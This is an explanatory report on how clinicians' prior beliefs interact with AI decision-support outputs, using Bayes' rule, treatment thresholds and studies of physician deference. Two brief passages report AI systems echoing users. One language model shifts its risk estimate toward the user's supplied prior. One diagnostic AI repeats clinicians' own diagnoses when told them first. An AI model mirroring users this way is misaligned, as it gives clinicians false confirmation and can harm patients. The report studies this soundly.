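# How clinicians' prior beliefs shape AI-assisted decisions, and whether documentation, training and explanation help

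## How a clinician combines a model's output with prior beliefs

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. What happens to the patient therefore depends on the tool's accuracy, what the clinician already believed, and how the clinician combines that belief with the output. A prior belief is what the clinician thinks is true before seeing the output, and how firmly. Updating is changing a belief in response to new information.

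*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the choice of treatment depends on what the clinician believes about the model's training data (the past cases from which the model learned). The model predicts that a patient with cancer has two months to live. One clinician believes that the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, so a very heavy treatment might give this patient more time. Another believes that those patients received the heaviest treatment available, so two months is what patients can expect even with full treatment, and palliative care would at least spare this one some pointless suffering. Neither clinician has reasoned badly, but they choose opposite treatments because they hold different beliefs about data that neither has seen.

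Decision-support tools produce different kinds of output. A diagnostic classifier estimates whether a condition is present now. CheXpert, the model that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of a set of abnormalities. A prognostic risk score estimates the chance of a future outcome. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, discuss a tool that estimates a patient's chance of surviving the year after an intervention. Large language models can also offer a diagnosis in conversation. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) does this better than primary care physicians, according to *Beyond autonomy* (2026), though it cannot practise medicine.

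US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and need not rely primarily on them. This condition only makes sense if clinicians have their own view to compare with the tool's recommendation.

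### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard for updating correctly. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 30% chance of infection is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after seeing the output. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable that output is if the patient has the condition than if not. For a tool that answers only "positive" or "negative", two familiar figures fix it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who get a positive result, and specificity is the share of patients without it who get a negative one. So:

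likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the clinician's belief unchanged. Ratios far above or below 1 change it a lot, but the final belief still depends on the prior one. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of the blood test for prostate specific antigen, for which a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10. That result raises the chance of prostate cancer from around 80% to about 98% in an 80-year-old man, but from 0.5% to less than 5% in a 25-year-old.

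Suppose a patient with a suspected urinary infection tests positive on a tool with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 58%. *Validity of the urinary dipstick test* (Chernaya, Søborg and Midttun, 2021) reports these figures for the white-cell strip of a urine dipstick in a Danish emergency department, and *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) uses a hypothetical AI tool with almost the same accuracy. The positive result is fairly weak evidence of infection. Its likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.42, or about 1.93, so an infected patient is slightly less than twice as likely as an uninfected one to test positive.

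A clinician who began at 30% had prior odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives 0.83, a probability of about 45%. A clinician who began at 70% had prior odds of 2.33, which become 4.5, or about 82%. Both updated correctly, but clinicians who start with different priors will still disagree even when they use the same output correctly. The ratio between their odds doesn't change, because each multiplies their odds by the same number.

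Many tools return a probability instead of a yes or no, and clinicians can easily go wrong by simply adopting it. Suppose a tool is well calibrated, so that about 40% of the patients to whom it gives 40% have the condition. Suppose also that the base rate is 20% among all the patients it assesses. An output of 40% then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is the odds of the output divided by the odds of the base rate (0.67/0.25). A clinician who began at 30% should move to about 53%, but only if the clinician's 30% rests on different evidence from the tool's 40%. If both come from the patient's age and symptoms, the clinician has counted that evidence twice.

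### The treatment threshold

A probability is not yet a decision. The treatment threshold is the probability, or in some cases the expected benefit, above which a clinician treats. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the approach for medicine, notably in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their formula:

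threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If H is 1.5 times B, the treatment threshold is a 60% probability of disease. In terms of odds, the rule is to treat when the posterior odds exceed H/B, which is 1.5 here.

Put the threshold for the suspected infection at 60%. The clinician who went from 30% to 45% withholds the antibiotic, and the clinician who went from 70% to 82% prescribes it. It would be a mistake to say that the tool led them there, though. They began on opposite sides of the threshold and would have made the same two decisions without it. Whether the tool can change anything depends on the starting point:

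| Belief before the result | After a positive result | After a negative result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 12% | None: no treatment either way |
| 50% | 66% | 25% | A positive result leads to treatment |
| 70% | 82% | 43% | A negative result stops treatment |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | None: treatment either way |

A positive result changes the decision only for clinicians whose prior estimate was between about 44% and 60%, and a negative result only for those between 60% and about 82%. Outside the full range of about 44% to 82%, the tool is useless for this decision, even if its accuracy figures are good. Pauker and Kassirer had already found that tests in general are worth doing only between two threshold probabilities. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) finds a similar pattern for AI in an economic model where consulting the tool has a cost. A physician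 in that model consults it only when the prior belief is in an intermediate range.

The threshold is partly a matter of values. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, it depends on how ill the patient is and on how much weight a particular clinician, or an informed patient, gives to the risks and benefits. Two clinicians who both arrive at 55% can therefore make different decisions without either being wrong about the facts.

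Prognostic tools need a different formula. They often predict the risk of the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. The diagnosis is not in doubt, and the relevant quantity is the risk of the event without treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the clinician should treat when this risk exceeds the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction (the fraction of events it prevents). Suppose an anticoagulant causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients, a bleed is as bad as a clot, and the drug halves the risk of clots. The threshold is then 0.02/0.5, or 4%, so a clinician who sees a predicted risk of 5% treats. A colleague who thinks the drug prevents only a quarter of clots has a threshold of 8% and wouldn't treat at the same predicted risk.

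### What the prior beliefs are about

The clinicians in these examples disagree about four separate things: the patient's condition, the effect of the treatment, the data developers used to train the model, and the tool's accuracy and sources.

A clinician's beliefs about the patient's condition supply the prior odds. In Habibzadeh's example, a general practitioner and a cardiologist differ in how they interpret the same test result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Each has learned how common heart attacks are among their own patients, and the rates are not the same, so both interpretations can be correct.

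Beliefs about a treatment's effect change the threshold with which the clinician compares the patient's risk. In the anticoagulant example, both clinicians accept the 5% risk estimate, but because they disagree about the drug, one has a treatment threshold of 4% and the other 8%.

Beliefs about the training data matter most for what Nyberg and colleagues call a treatment-naive prognostic model, one that predicts a future outcome without taking the treatment as an input. Such a model learns the outcomes of past patients under whatever care they received. Its output does not show how doctors treated those patients (the historical treatment policy), so the clinician has to know or guess it. The two-month prognosis shows how much can depend on that guess. The clot example has the same weakness. Its formula requires the risk without treatment, and if many of the past patients were on anticoagulants,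 the model's 5% is not that risk.

The tool's accuracy determines the likelihood ratio, so a clinician who believes that the specificity is 90% when it is 58% will multiply the prior odds by about 8 instead of 1.93. The tool's sources determine how much its output adds to what the clinician already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a physician who draws on medical training, experience and the consultation, and an AI system that draws on textbooks and large stores of past records. Information that the two share should count only once. Counting it twice, by treating the two sources as independent, is called correlation neglect. With a language model, the shared information may even be the clinician's own hunch, since *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that the model's risk estimate shifts towards whatever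 prior risk the user supplies.

### Belief error and updating error

A clinician can make two kinds of error that look the same to an observer. A belief error is a false prior belief, such as one about what data the developers used to train the model. An updating error is combining information incorrectly despite knowing the relevant facts.

Two hypothetical clinicians in the urinary infection example both start at 30% and should both reach 45% after the positive result, but each makes a different mistake. The first believes the tool's specificity is 92%, when it is 58%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.81/0.08, about 10, and correct arithmetic takes this clinician to 81%. The second knows the specificity is 58% but takes the sensitivity of 81% to be the probability that a patient with a positive result is infected, and so also arrives at 81%. (Habibzadeh thinks most clinicians misinterpret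 sensitivity and specificity because they want to know the inverse probability.) Both clinicians prescribe an antibiotic that they should have withheld.

If both clinicians are told that the specificity is 58%, the one with the false belief recalculates, gets 45% and stops the prescription. The other, who confused the two probabilities, has learned nothing new and carries on. Practice in probabilistic reasoning could help that second clinician, but it would do nothing for the first, whose reasoning was already sound. Nyberg and colleagues stress that sound reasoning is not enough. The user in their 2-Step Agent model applies Bayes' rule perfectly, yet a single false prior belief can still leave that user's patients worse off than if there had been no tool. Anyone proposing a remedy for bad decisions with a tool therefore needs to know which error is causing them.

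Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide the shortfall in a person's decisions into parts, including "prior loss", which comes from starting with the wrong beliefs, and "updating loss", which comes from departing from Bayes' rule. They separate these from losses caused by misreading the display or choosing the wrong action for one's beliefs. They mainly argue that researchers can blame a bad decision on bias only if participants had the information a rational person would have needed to decide well. They reviewed 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in even one experimental condition. In the other 29, what looks like faulty reasoning may have been a sensible guess about information the researchers did not provide.

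An experimenter can state the facts first and see whether the error persists. This is a much better test, but it isn't conclusive, because a clinician can read a figure and not believe it. Agarwal and colleagues model how radiologists depart from Bayes' rule, but leave open whether the radiologists update incorrectly or update correctly from mistaken beliefs about how the AI works.

The usual remedies affect the two errors differently. Documentation is what the provider tells users about a model as a whole, covering its data, purpose, accuracy and limits. Training is the teaching and practice clinicians get before or while using a tool. Explanation is information about why the tool gave this output for this patient, such as which part of an X-ray most influenced the result.

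Documentation supplies facts, so at most it can directly correct belief errors, and only in clinicians who read and believe it. Training could in principle correct both kinds of error, since a course can teach facts about a tool and also give practice in the reasoning. It is less clear what explanations should correct. An explanation might reveal that the tool relied on something the clinician had already taken into account, which would help. But Kostick-Quenet and Gerke repeat a warning that software often generates these explanations after the fact, and that they may not be the actual reasons for the prediction. A clinician who takes one at face value may form a new false belief about the tool.

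## Beliefs about the patient: when different decisions from the same output are justified

Two clinicians who see the same output and make different decisions may both be right. Whether the difference is a fault depends on its cause, which can't be identified from the decisions alone.

Dependence on prior beliefs is how far the decision changes when the output stays fixed and the user's prior beliefs vary. To put a number on it for a yes-or-no treatment, suppose that a large group of clinicians all see the same output for the same patient and all have the same treatment threshold. If a share p of them would treat, the chance that two of them picked at random would disagree is:

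dependence = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The chance that two colleagues disagree is 0 if everyone decides alike and at most 0.5, when they split evenly. In the urinary infection example, where the treatment threshold was 60%, clinicians treat after a positive result only if they put the probability of infection above about 44% before the test. If 70% of a department started above that level, two colleagues would disagree 42% of the time. With a much better test, with a positive likelihood ratio of 50, everyone who started above 3% would treat, and the disagreement would almost disappear.

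Clinicians with different priors can disagree even after updating correctly, so a high figure doesn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. A low figure isn't reassuring, because the figure would also be 0 if everyone stopped thinking about the patient and followed the tool's recommendation.

### Evidence, estimates and values

Suppose two clinicians both put the chance of a urinary infection at 30% after reading the patient's notes. One then examines the patient and finds tenderness over a kidney, a sign the tool doesn't take into account. If this sign is three times as common in infected patients as in others, that clinician's estimate rises to about 56%. A positive result from the tool raises it to 71%, so the clinician prescribes an antibiotic. The same result raises the other clinician's estimate from 30% to 45%, so that clinician withholds the antibiotic. Each decision is right given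 the evidence the clinician had. If they discuss the patient, they should end up agreeing.

Disagreement of this kind is justified, but it benefits patients only if the clinician's knowledge adds something to the output, and sometimes it adds little. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) studied four years of alerts warning hospital doctors that a patient was at high risk of dying. The doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the 1,830 alerts they answered. Classing patients as high-risk only when the doctor agreed with the alert predicted deaths within 30 days about as well as raising the alert's cut-off from 25% to 50%. Both methods predicted poorly, scoring about 0.55 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Doctors tended to disagree when the patient was younger or less severely ill, which a mortality model has probably already taken into account.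 *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reports a similar result for 724 patients. Adding physicians' judgment to an algorithm's predictions cut the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance, although using their judgment only for selected patients might still help.

Now suppose both clinicians have examined the patient and found the same things, yet one starts at a 30% probability of infection and the other at 70%. At least one of them is wrong, because the share of such patients who have an infection can't be both 30% and 70%. This is hard to dispute for common conditions, where someone can count the cases, although some philosophers would object that two reasonable people can hold different priors on the same evidence. Both clinicians may update flawlessly, so the mistake is a belief error, and learning the true base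 rate should correct it.

Clinicians can also agree on everything about the patient and still choose differently. Suppose two clinicians both put the probability that a patient needs an antibiotic at 45%. If one thinks a needless antibiotic does 1.5 times as much harm as a needed one does good, and the other thinks it does half as much, their treatment thresholds are 60% and 33%. Only the second clinician treats, and neither need be wrong. This isn't dependence on prior beliefs, because the definition holds the threshold fixed, but the prescriptions alone can't show whether the clinicians' beliefs or their thresholds differed. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) faces the same problem with doctors' diagnoses in pregnancy, which may differ because of the doctors' information, their incentives or both.

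Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, measured the effect of values directly. They gave 200 general practitioners (GPs) in England nine descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer. The GPs judged the risk and said how likely they were to refer the patient urgently, both before and after seeing an algorithm's risk estimate. GPs who saw more benefit to patients in referral, or who thought a missed cancer much worse than a needless referral, were more likely to refer even when they judged the risk to be the same. The algorithm lowered their risk judgments but didn't significantly weaken the effect of their values. Asked how many fruitless referrals they would accept to find one cancer, the median GP said 33, which is close to the official referral threshold of a 3% risk. But 17% would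 accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1%. (The answers to this particular question did not predict the GPs' referrals, so perhaps few of them act on such a number.)

Clinicians' values can justify different decisions only up to a point, because the patient's values matter most. Treatment should differ between patients who want different things, but it is harder to defend treating the same patient differently depending on who is on duty.

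A department could use these distinctions to examine disagreements between clinicians. The clinicians would first share what they know about the patient, then compare their probabilities, and then their thresholds. Only a difference in probability that remains after they share this evidence must involve an error.

Identical decisions are therefore the wrong goal. Enforcing them would remove justified differences along with mistakes, and clinicians can also all make the same mistake. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and only 47% of their choices were optimal according to ratings by five sepsis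 experts. If the physicians who saw a single AI recommendation had always followed it, they would all have agreed, but only 32% of their choices would have been optimal, compared with the 56% that actually were.

### How accurate the starting estimates are

Clinicians who read the same written case have the same evidence about the patient, so if their starting estimates differ, at least one of them is wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them still in training, to estimate the probability of disease before a test and after each possible result. Most estimates were far too high, and they varied widely. One case described a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The middle half of the estimates that he had a urinary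 infection ranged from 10% to 50%, but the evidence supported 1% at most.

The table below gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the top of the evidence-based range in brackets. The last two columns are rough calculations from the same figures, one correcting only the starting estimate and the other only the likelihood ratio implied by the practitioners' answers.

| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | If only the start were right | If only the likelihood ratio were right |
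|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (42%) | 95% (65%) | 78% | 91% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.3%) | 50% (9%) | 12% | 63% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (4.4%) | 70% (11%) | 49% | 23% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (1%) | 80% (8.3%) | 8% | 69% |

For pneumonia, breast cancer and urinary infection, correcting the starting estimate would help far more than correcting the likelihood ratio. This fits Morgan and colleagues' conclusion that most of the overestimation came from the starting estimate. The stress test is an exception, because practitioners treated a positive result as about eight times stronger evidence than it is, and this caused more error than their starting estimate did. They may have been wrong about the test's accuracy, or they may have known it and used it incorrectly.

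Another question in the survey described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, and asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. The question gave practitioners all the facts they needed, so this is an updating error, not the result of a false belief. The same group of clinicians therefore made both kinds of error, and telling them the right base rates would have corrected only the false beliefs.

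Overestimates are common elsewhere too. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul overestimated diagnosis probabilities in all six scenarios. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) compared 157 GPs' estimates of bowel cancer risk with those of QCancer, a validated risk calculator. The GPs' estimates were higher 70% of the time and lower 23% of the time.

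These studies may exaggerate the problem. A case that asks about only one disease draws attention away from the alternatives, and clinicians rarely make numerical estimates at work. But the errors extended to treatment decisions. In a case like that of the man with foul-smelling urine, 71% of the US practitioners said they would give antibiotics after a positive culture.

### What physicians do when the AI disagrees

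Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, looked at what happens to a first assessment once an AI tool contradicts it. They surveyed 420 US primary care physicians in three steps and randomised what each physician saw at every step. Physicians first read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and rated whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or for an ADHD referral. They then read a short or a long description of a hypothetical AI tool. Last, they saw the tool's recommendation to treat (meaning to prescribe or refer) or not to treat, and made a final decision. Chance therefore decided which recommendation they saw, whatever they had thought at the start. These are the shares who changed their decision:

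| First assessment | AI recommended treatment | AI recommended no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | 5% | 22% |
| Not a good candidate | 67% | 18% |

Physicians deferred to the tool much more often when it recommended treatment than when it advised against it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may feel compelled to follow a recommendation to act, perhaps because they fear liability if they decline.

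A simpler possible explanation is that the physicians responded more strongly to stronger evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's recommendation to treat came with a score in the 95th percentile for suitability, which is a strong signal. The recommendation not to treat came with a score in the 52nd, which describes an average patient and should hardly change anyone's mind. The design can't separate a response to stronger evidence from a preference for action.

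The 18% is also odd, because these physicians had judged the patient unsuitable and the AI agreed, yet they chose to treat her. Some may never have changed their minds, since the first question asked whether she was a good candidate and the last asked what the physician would do. If we take the rates of change under agreement as background and subtract them, disagreement still accounts for about 48 percentage points when the AI recommended treatment and 17 when it didn't.

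Physicians also underreported the AI's influence on their decisions, either because they didn't notice it or because they were reluctant to admit it. Of those who had judged the patient unsuitable and then saw a recommendation to treat, 67% changed their decision, but only 27% said they would have decided differently without the AI.

### Whether a tool helps only by contradicting the clinician

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that the central difficulty is disagreement between algorithm and physician. An algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes conflicting with the physician's judgment, but they say physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it could lead them to the right answer. They conclude that accurate recommendations are not enough, because an algorithm also has to change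 the minds of physicians who are wrong, and they suggest structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms interact.

Their premise about conflict is nearly true by definition if only the accuracy of the final diagnosis matters, because a tool that always repeated the physician's answer couldn't improve that accuracy. But a tool can change what happens to a patient without contradicting anyone. For example, a clinician who thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely has no settled view, and a positive result that raises the probability to 66% decides the question.

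An output can also help when it agrees with the clinician. Suppose a clinician is 70% sure of an infection and would order a scan before treating unless the probability was at least 80%. A positive result raises the clinician's estimate to 82%, so the clinician treats the patient without the scan. In the hospitals that Saleska and colleagues studied, doctors who agreed with a mortality alert were much more likely to record a goals-of-care conversation with the patient, which the alerts were meant to prompt. Some of those doctors might have had the conversation without the alert.

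Agreement from an AI tool justifies extra confidence only if the tool reached its answer independently. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial of an AI system for diagnosis, 96% to 97% of clinicians said that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their own list of possible diagnoses. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them first, and 3% of the time when it gave its opinion before the clinician. Much of the agreement probably came from the AI repeating what the clinician had told it.

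The claim that physicians can't handle conflict is too strong. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, measured how far GPs moved their cancer risk estimates towards an algorithm's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate)

On average, GPs gave the algorithm's advice a weight of about a half, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its figure. They kept their own estimate 29% of the time and adopted the algorithm's 27% of the time, and they discounted its advice only slightly when it was far from their own view. Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* deferred even more often, accepting the AI's answer in 79% of 499 disagreements over ear images. This was usually the right choice because the tool was so accurate. Their final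 diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer and 32% of those where they didn't.

Advice of uneven quality is harder to use. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference in this shift between good and poor recommendations. But many physicians who saw a poor recommendation chose a treatment one step away from it, with slightly more or less fluid or medication, and these choices were optimal far more often than those further off. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, had already seen some intensive care clinicians follow parts of a recommendation and reject or delay others. Even a wrong recommendation might therefore help if it makes a physician look at the case again,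 though the evidence is weak, since physicians with the single recommendation did not do significantly better than unaided ones. A narrower version of Marwaha and colleagues' argument still holds, which is that physicians can use advice that conflicts with their own view but are not good at telling when they should.

### Confirmation bias and anchoring as weights

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe two familiar biases as departures from Bayes' rule. If the prior odds already include the clinician's other evidence about the patient, their formula reduces to:

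posterior odds = (prior odds)^γ × (likelihood ratio)^β

When γ and β are both 1, this is the ordinary rule. Confirmation bias gives the prior too much weight (γ above 1), and anchoring gives the AI's output too much weight (β above 1). Anchoring can arise when people see the AI's answer before forming their own.

Either bias can reverse a decision in the urinary infection example. A clinician who starts at 30% and gets a positive result should raise the estimate to 45% and withhold the antibiotic. With a β of 2, the same clinician reaches 61% and prescribes it. A clinician who starts at 70% and gets a negative result should lower the estimate to 43% and stop the antibiotic. With a γ of 2, the estimate falls only to 64% and the clinician continues it.

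The formula simplifies both biases. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026), confirmation bias also affects which evidence a clinician looks for, as when a doctor orders only the tests likely to support a favoured diagnosis. Rastogi and colleagues allow for selective use of evidence with a third exponent, on the case evidence. The word "anchoring" is also confusing. In Rastogi and colleagues' formula the anchor is the AI's answer, but Pálfi and colleagues use the word for staying too close to one's own first estimate, which has the opposite effect on the decision.

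Experiments with clinicians have found behaviour that looks like these biases but can have other causes. In the 2022 cancer study, the odds that GPs changed their inclination to refer were about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. This could be a bias towards alarming news, or it could reflect a low threshold for referral. A GP who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than a needless referral may still want to refer after lowering their estimate of the risk. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, which is a clearer sign of anchoring.

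Even a well-measured weight would not show which kind of error a clinician had made. Squaring a likelihood ratio of 1.93 gives about 3.7, but a clinician who applied Bayes' rule perfectly and believed the tool's specificity was 78% instead of 58% would get the same result. Similarly, squaring the prior odds of a clinician whose prior probability is 30% has the same effect as starting with a prior probability of 16%.

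## Beliefs about the treatment that past patients received

In Nyberg and colleagues' cancer example, two clinicians see the same two-month forecast but choose opposite treatments, because they disagree about how heavily doctors treated the past patients in the training data. The forecast could be perfectly accurate whichever clinician is right.

A forecast can also change what a clinician believes about the treatment itself. In a variation on the example, the clinician believes that all the past patients received treatment and that treated patients usually survive for 6 to 12 months. A forecast of two months conflicts with these beliefs but doesn't show which one is wrong. The clinician might conclude that some past patients went untreated and that the new patient resembles them, so treatment could still help. Or the clinician might conclude that the treatment works less well than expected,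 and withhold it.

Both difficulties arise with treatment-naive models, which do not take the treatment as an input. The name is confusing because doctors normally call a patient "treatment-naive" if they have not yet had a treatment, and *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) uses the term in that sense. A treatment-naive model may well have been trained on data from patients who had a lot of treatment.

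### Real models that invite the mistake

In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) collect medical cases in which a prediction could easily mislead someone about a treatment's effect. They sort the cases by whether the model's developers made treatment an input, used only treated or only untreated patients, or ignored treatment.

The PREDICT equations estimate a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of their inputs is whether the person takes blood-pressure medication. Researchers developed them from the primary care records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, the estimate is 11%. It falls to 8% if the user changes only the medication entry to "no". The gap probably arises because doctors had prescribed the medication to people with a history of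 high blood pressure. That history raises the risk and isn't in the model, so the medication entry partly stands in for it. A clinician who believed that the drug itself added the three points would stop prescribing it.

Including the treatment in a model therefore doesn't make the model safe for treatment decisions, and leaving out treated patients doesn't help much either. If the developers of PREDICT had used only people who weren't on the medication, the estimate for this woman would still have been about 8%, and it would still describe people whom doctors had seen no need to treat. Other models leave out untreated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received it, so they had no information about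 what happens to patients without the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

A model that ignores treatment predicts what van Geloven and colleagues call risks "under current care". The best-known example is a model that predicted the risk of death for patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care, and so few of them had died. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have taken that care away.

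QRISK3, which GPs in the UK use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a less visible version of the problem. It predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. According to *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), the developers used data from people who weren't taking statins at the start, but ignored any statins they took later. Someone may therefore appear to be at low risk partly because similar people went on to take statins. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (2017) warns that models meant to predict outcomes without treatment are often built from data in which some patients were treated.

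How much this matters depends on how many past patients had the treatment and how well it works. Suppose that a share s of similar past patients took a drug that cuts the risk by a fraction r. If doctors gave it to them regardless of their underlying risk, then:

risk without treatment = predicted risk / (1 − s × r)

The anticoagulant in the earlier example halves the risk of a clot and is worth giving when the risk without treatment is above 4%. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 3%. A clinician who believes that none of the past patients took the drug will withhold it. But if 80% of them took it, the risk without treatment is 0.03/0.6, or 5%, and the patient should have the drug. The clinician has reasoned correctly from a false belief, which the developers could correct by reporting the share of past patients who took the drug. The adjusted risk would still be rough, because doctors consider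 risk when they prescribe. As the asthma case shows, the patients who look safest may be the ones who had the most treatment.

People do draw these false conclusions. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so some of the harm from smoking was probably counted under those diseases. Its developers warned readers not to interpret the figures as cause and effect, but policy-makers at first concluded that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

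### How the 2-Step Agent works

Nyberg and colleagues built the 2-Step Agent to calculate how such beliefs affect patients. It is a computer model of a clinician who uses a prediction tool. The two steps in the name are updating beliefs after seeing a prediction, and then choosing a treatment. A full run goes like this:

1. **Past patients.** A set of equations generates the patients from whom the tool will learn. In the main simulation, each patient has a body weight, a dose of chemotherapy and a survival time in months. Doctors set the dose mainly by weight, and both weight and dose affect survival.
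2. **The tool.** A simple statistical model (a linear regression) learns from 1,000 of these patients to predict survival from weight alone. It is treatment-naive, because the dose is not an input.
3. **The clinician's beliefs.** The clinician knows what kind of model it is, what its inputs are and how many patients it learned from. The clinician is unsure about the typical weight of past patients, the doses they received, their outcomes and the effect of the treatment. For each of these, the clinician has a best guess and a degree of confidence in it.
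4. **The update.** A new patient arrives, and the clinician sees the patient's weight and the tool's prediction. The clinician works backwards to the training data that would have led the model to make this prediction. Bayes' rule then makes every combination of beliefs that fits the prediction more probable, and the others less so.
5. **The decision.** From the updated beliefs, the clinician estimates how many months the patient would gain from a dose of 20 units instead of 10. If the expected gain is more than five months, the patient gets 20 units.
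6. **The comparison.** The true equations give the patient's expected survival on the chosen dose. Nyberg and colleagues compare this with the dose that the same clinician would have chosen without the tool.

These are the equations for past patients, leaving out the random variation between them:

dose = 2 + 0.125 × weight

survival in months = 12 − 0.1 × weight + dose

A patient with the average weight of 80 would have received 12 units and survived for 16 months. Each unit of dose adds a month, so every patient would live ten months longer on 20 units than on 10. This is well over the five-month threshold, so 20 units is always the right choice.

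Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the tool learns:

predicted survival = 14 + 0.025 × weight

Weight itself shortens survival, but the tool predicts slightly longer survival for heavier patients because doctors gave past heavier patients more of the drug, and they did better as a result. This is the same problem as in the asthma example, and it occurs even in a very simple model that is as accurate as its inputs allow.

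### One prediction, two opposite effects

Nyberg and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. A patient's outcome, where higher is better, depends on a known characteristic x and on treatment:

outcome = x + effect × treatment + random variation

The treatment value can be negative, which makes sense if zero stands for some standard dose. The tool doesn't use the treatment as an input, so its best possible prediction is x plus the treatment effect multiplied by the average past treatment. In one possible world, the treatment helps and past patients had more than the standard dose, while in another it harms and they had less.

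| | Treatment helps | Treatment harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average past treatment | 1 | −1 |
| Effect of one unit | 1 | −1 |
| Tool's prediction | x + 1 | x + 1 |
| Expected outcome when x = 1, with one extra unit | 2 | 0 |
| Expected outcome when x = 1, with the standard dose | 1 | 1 |

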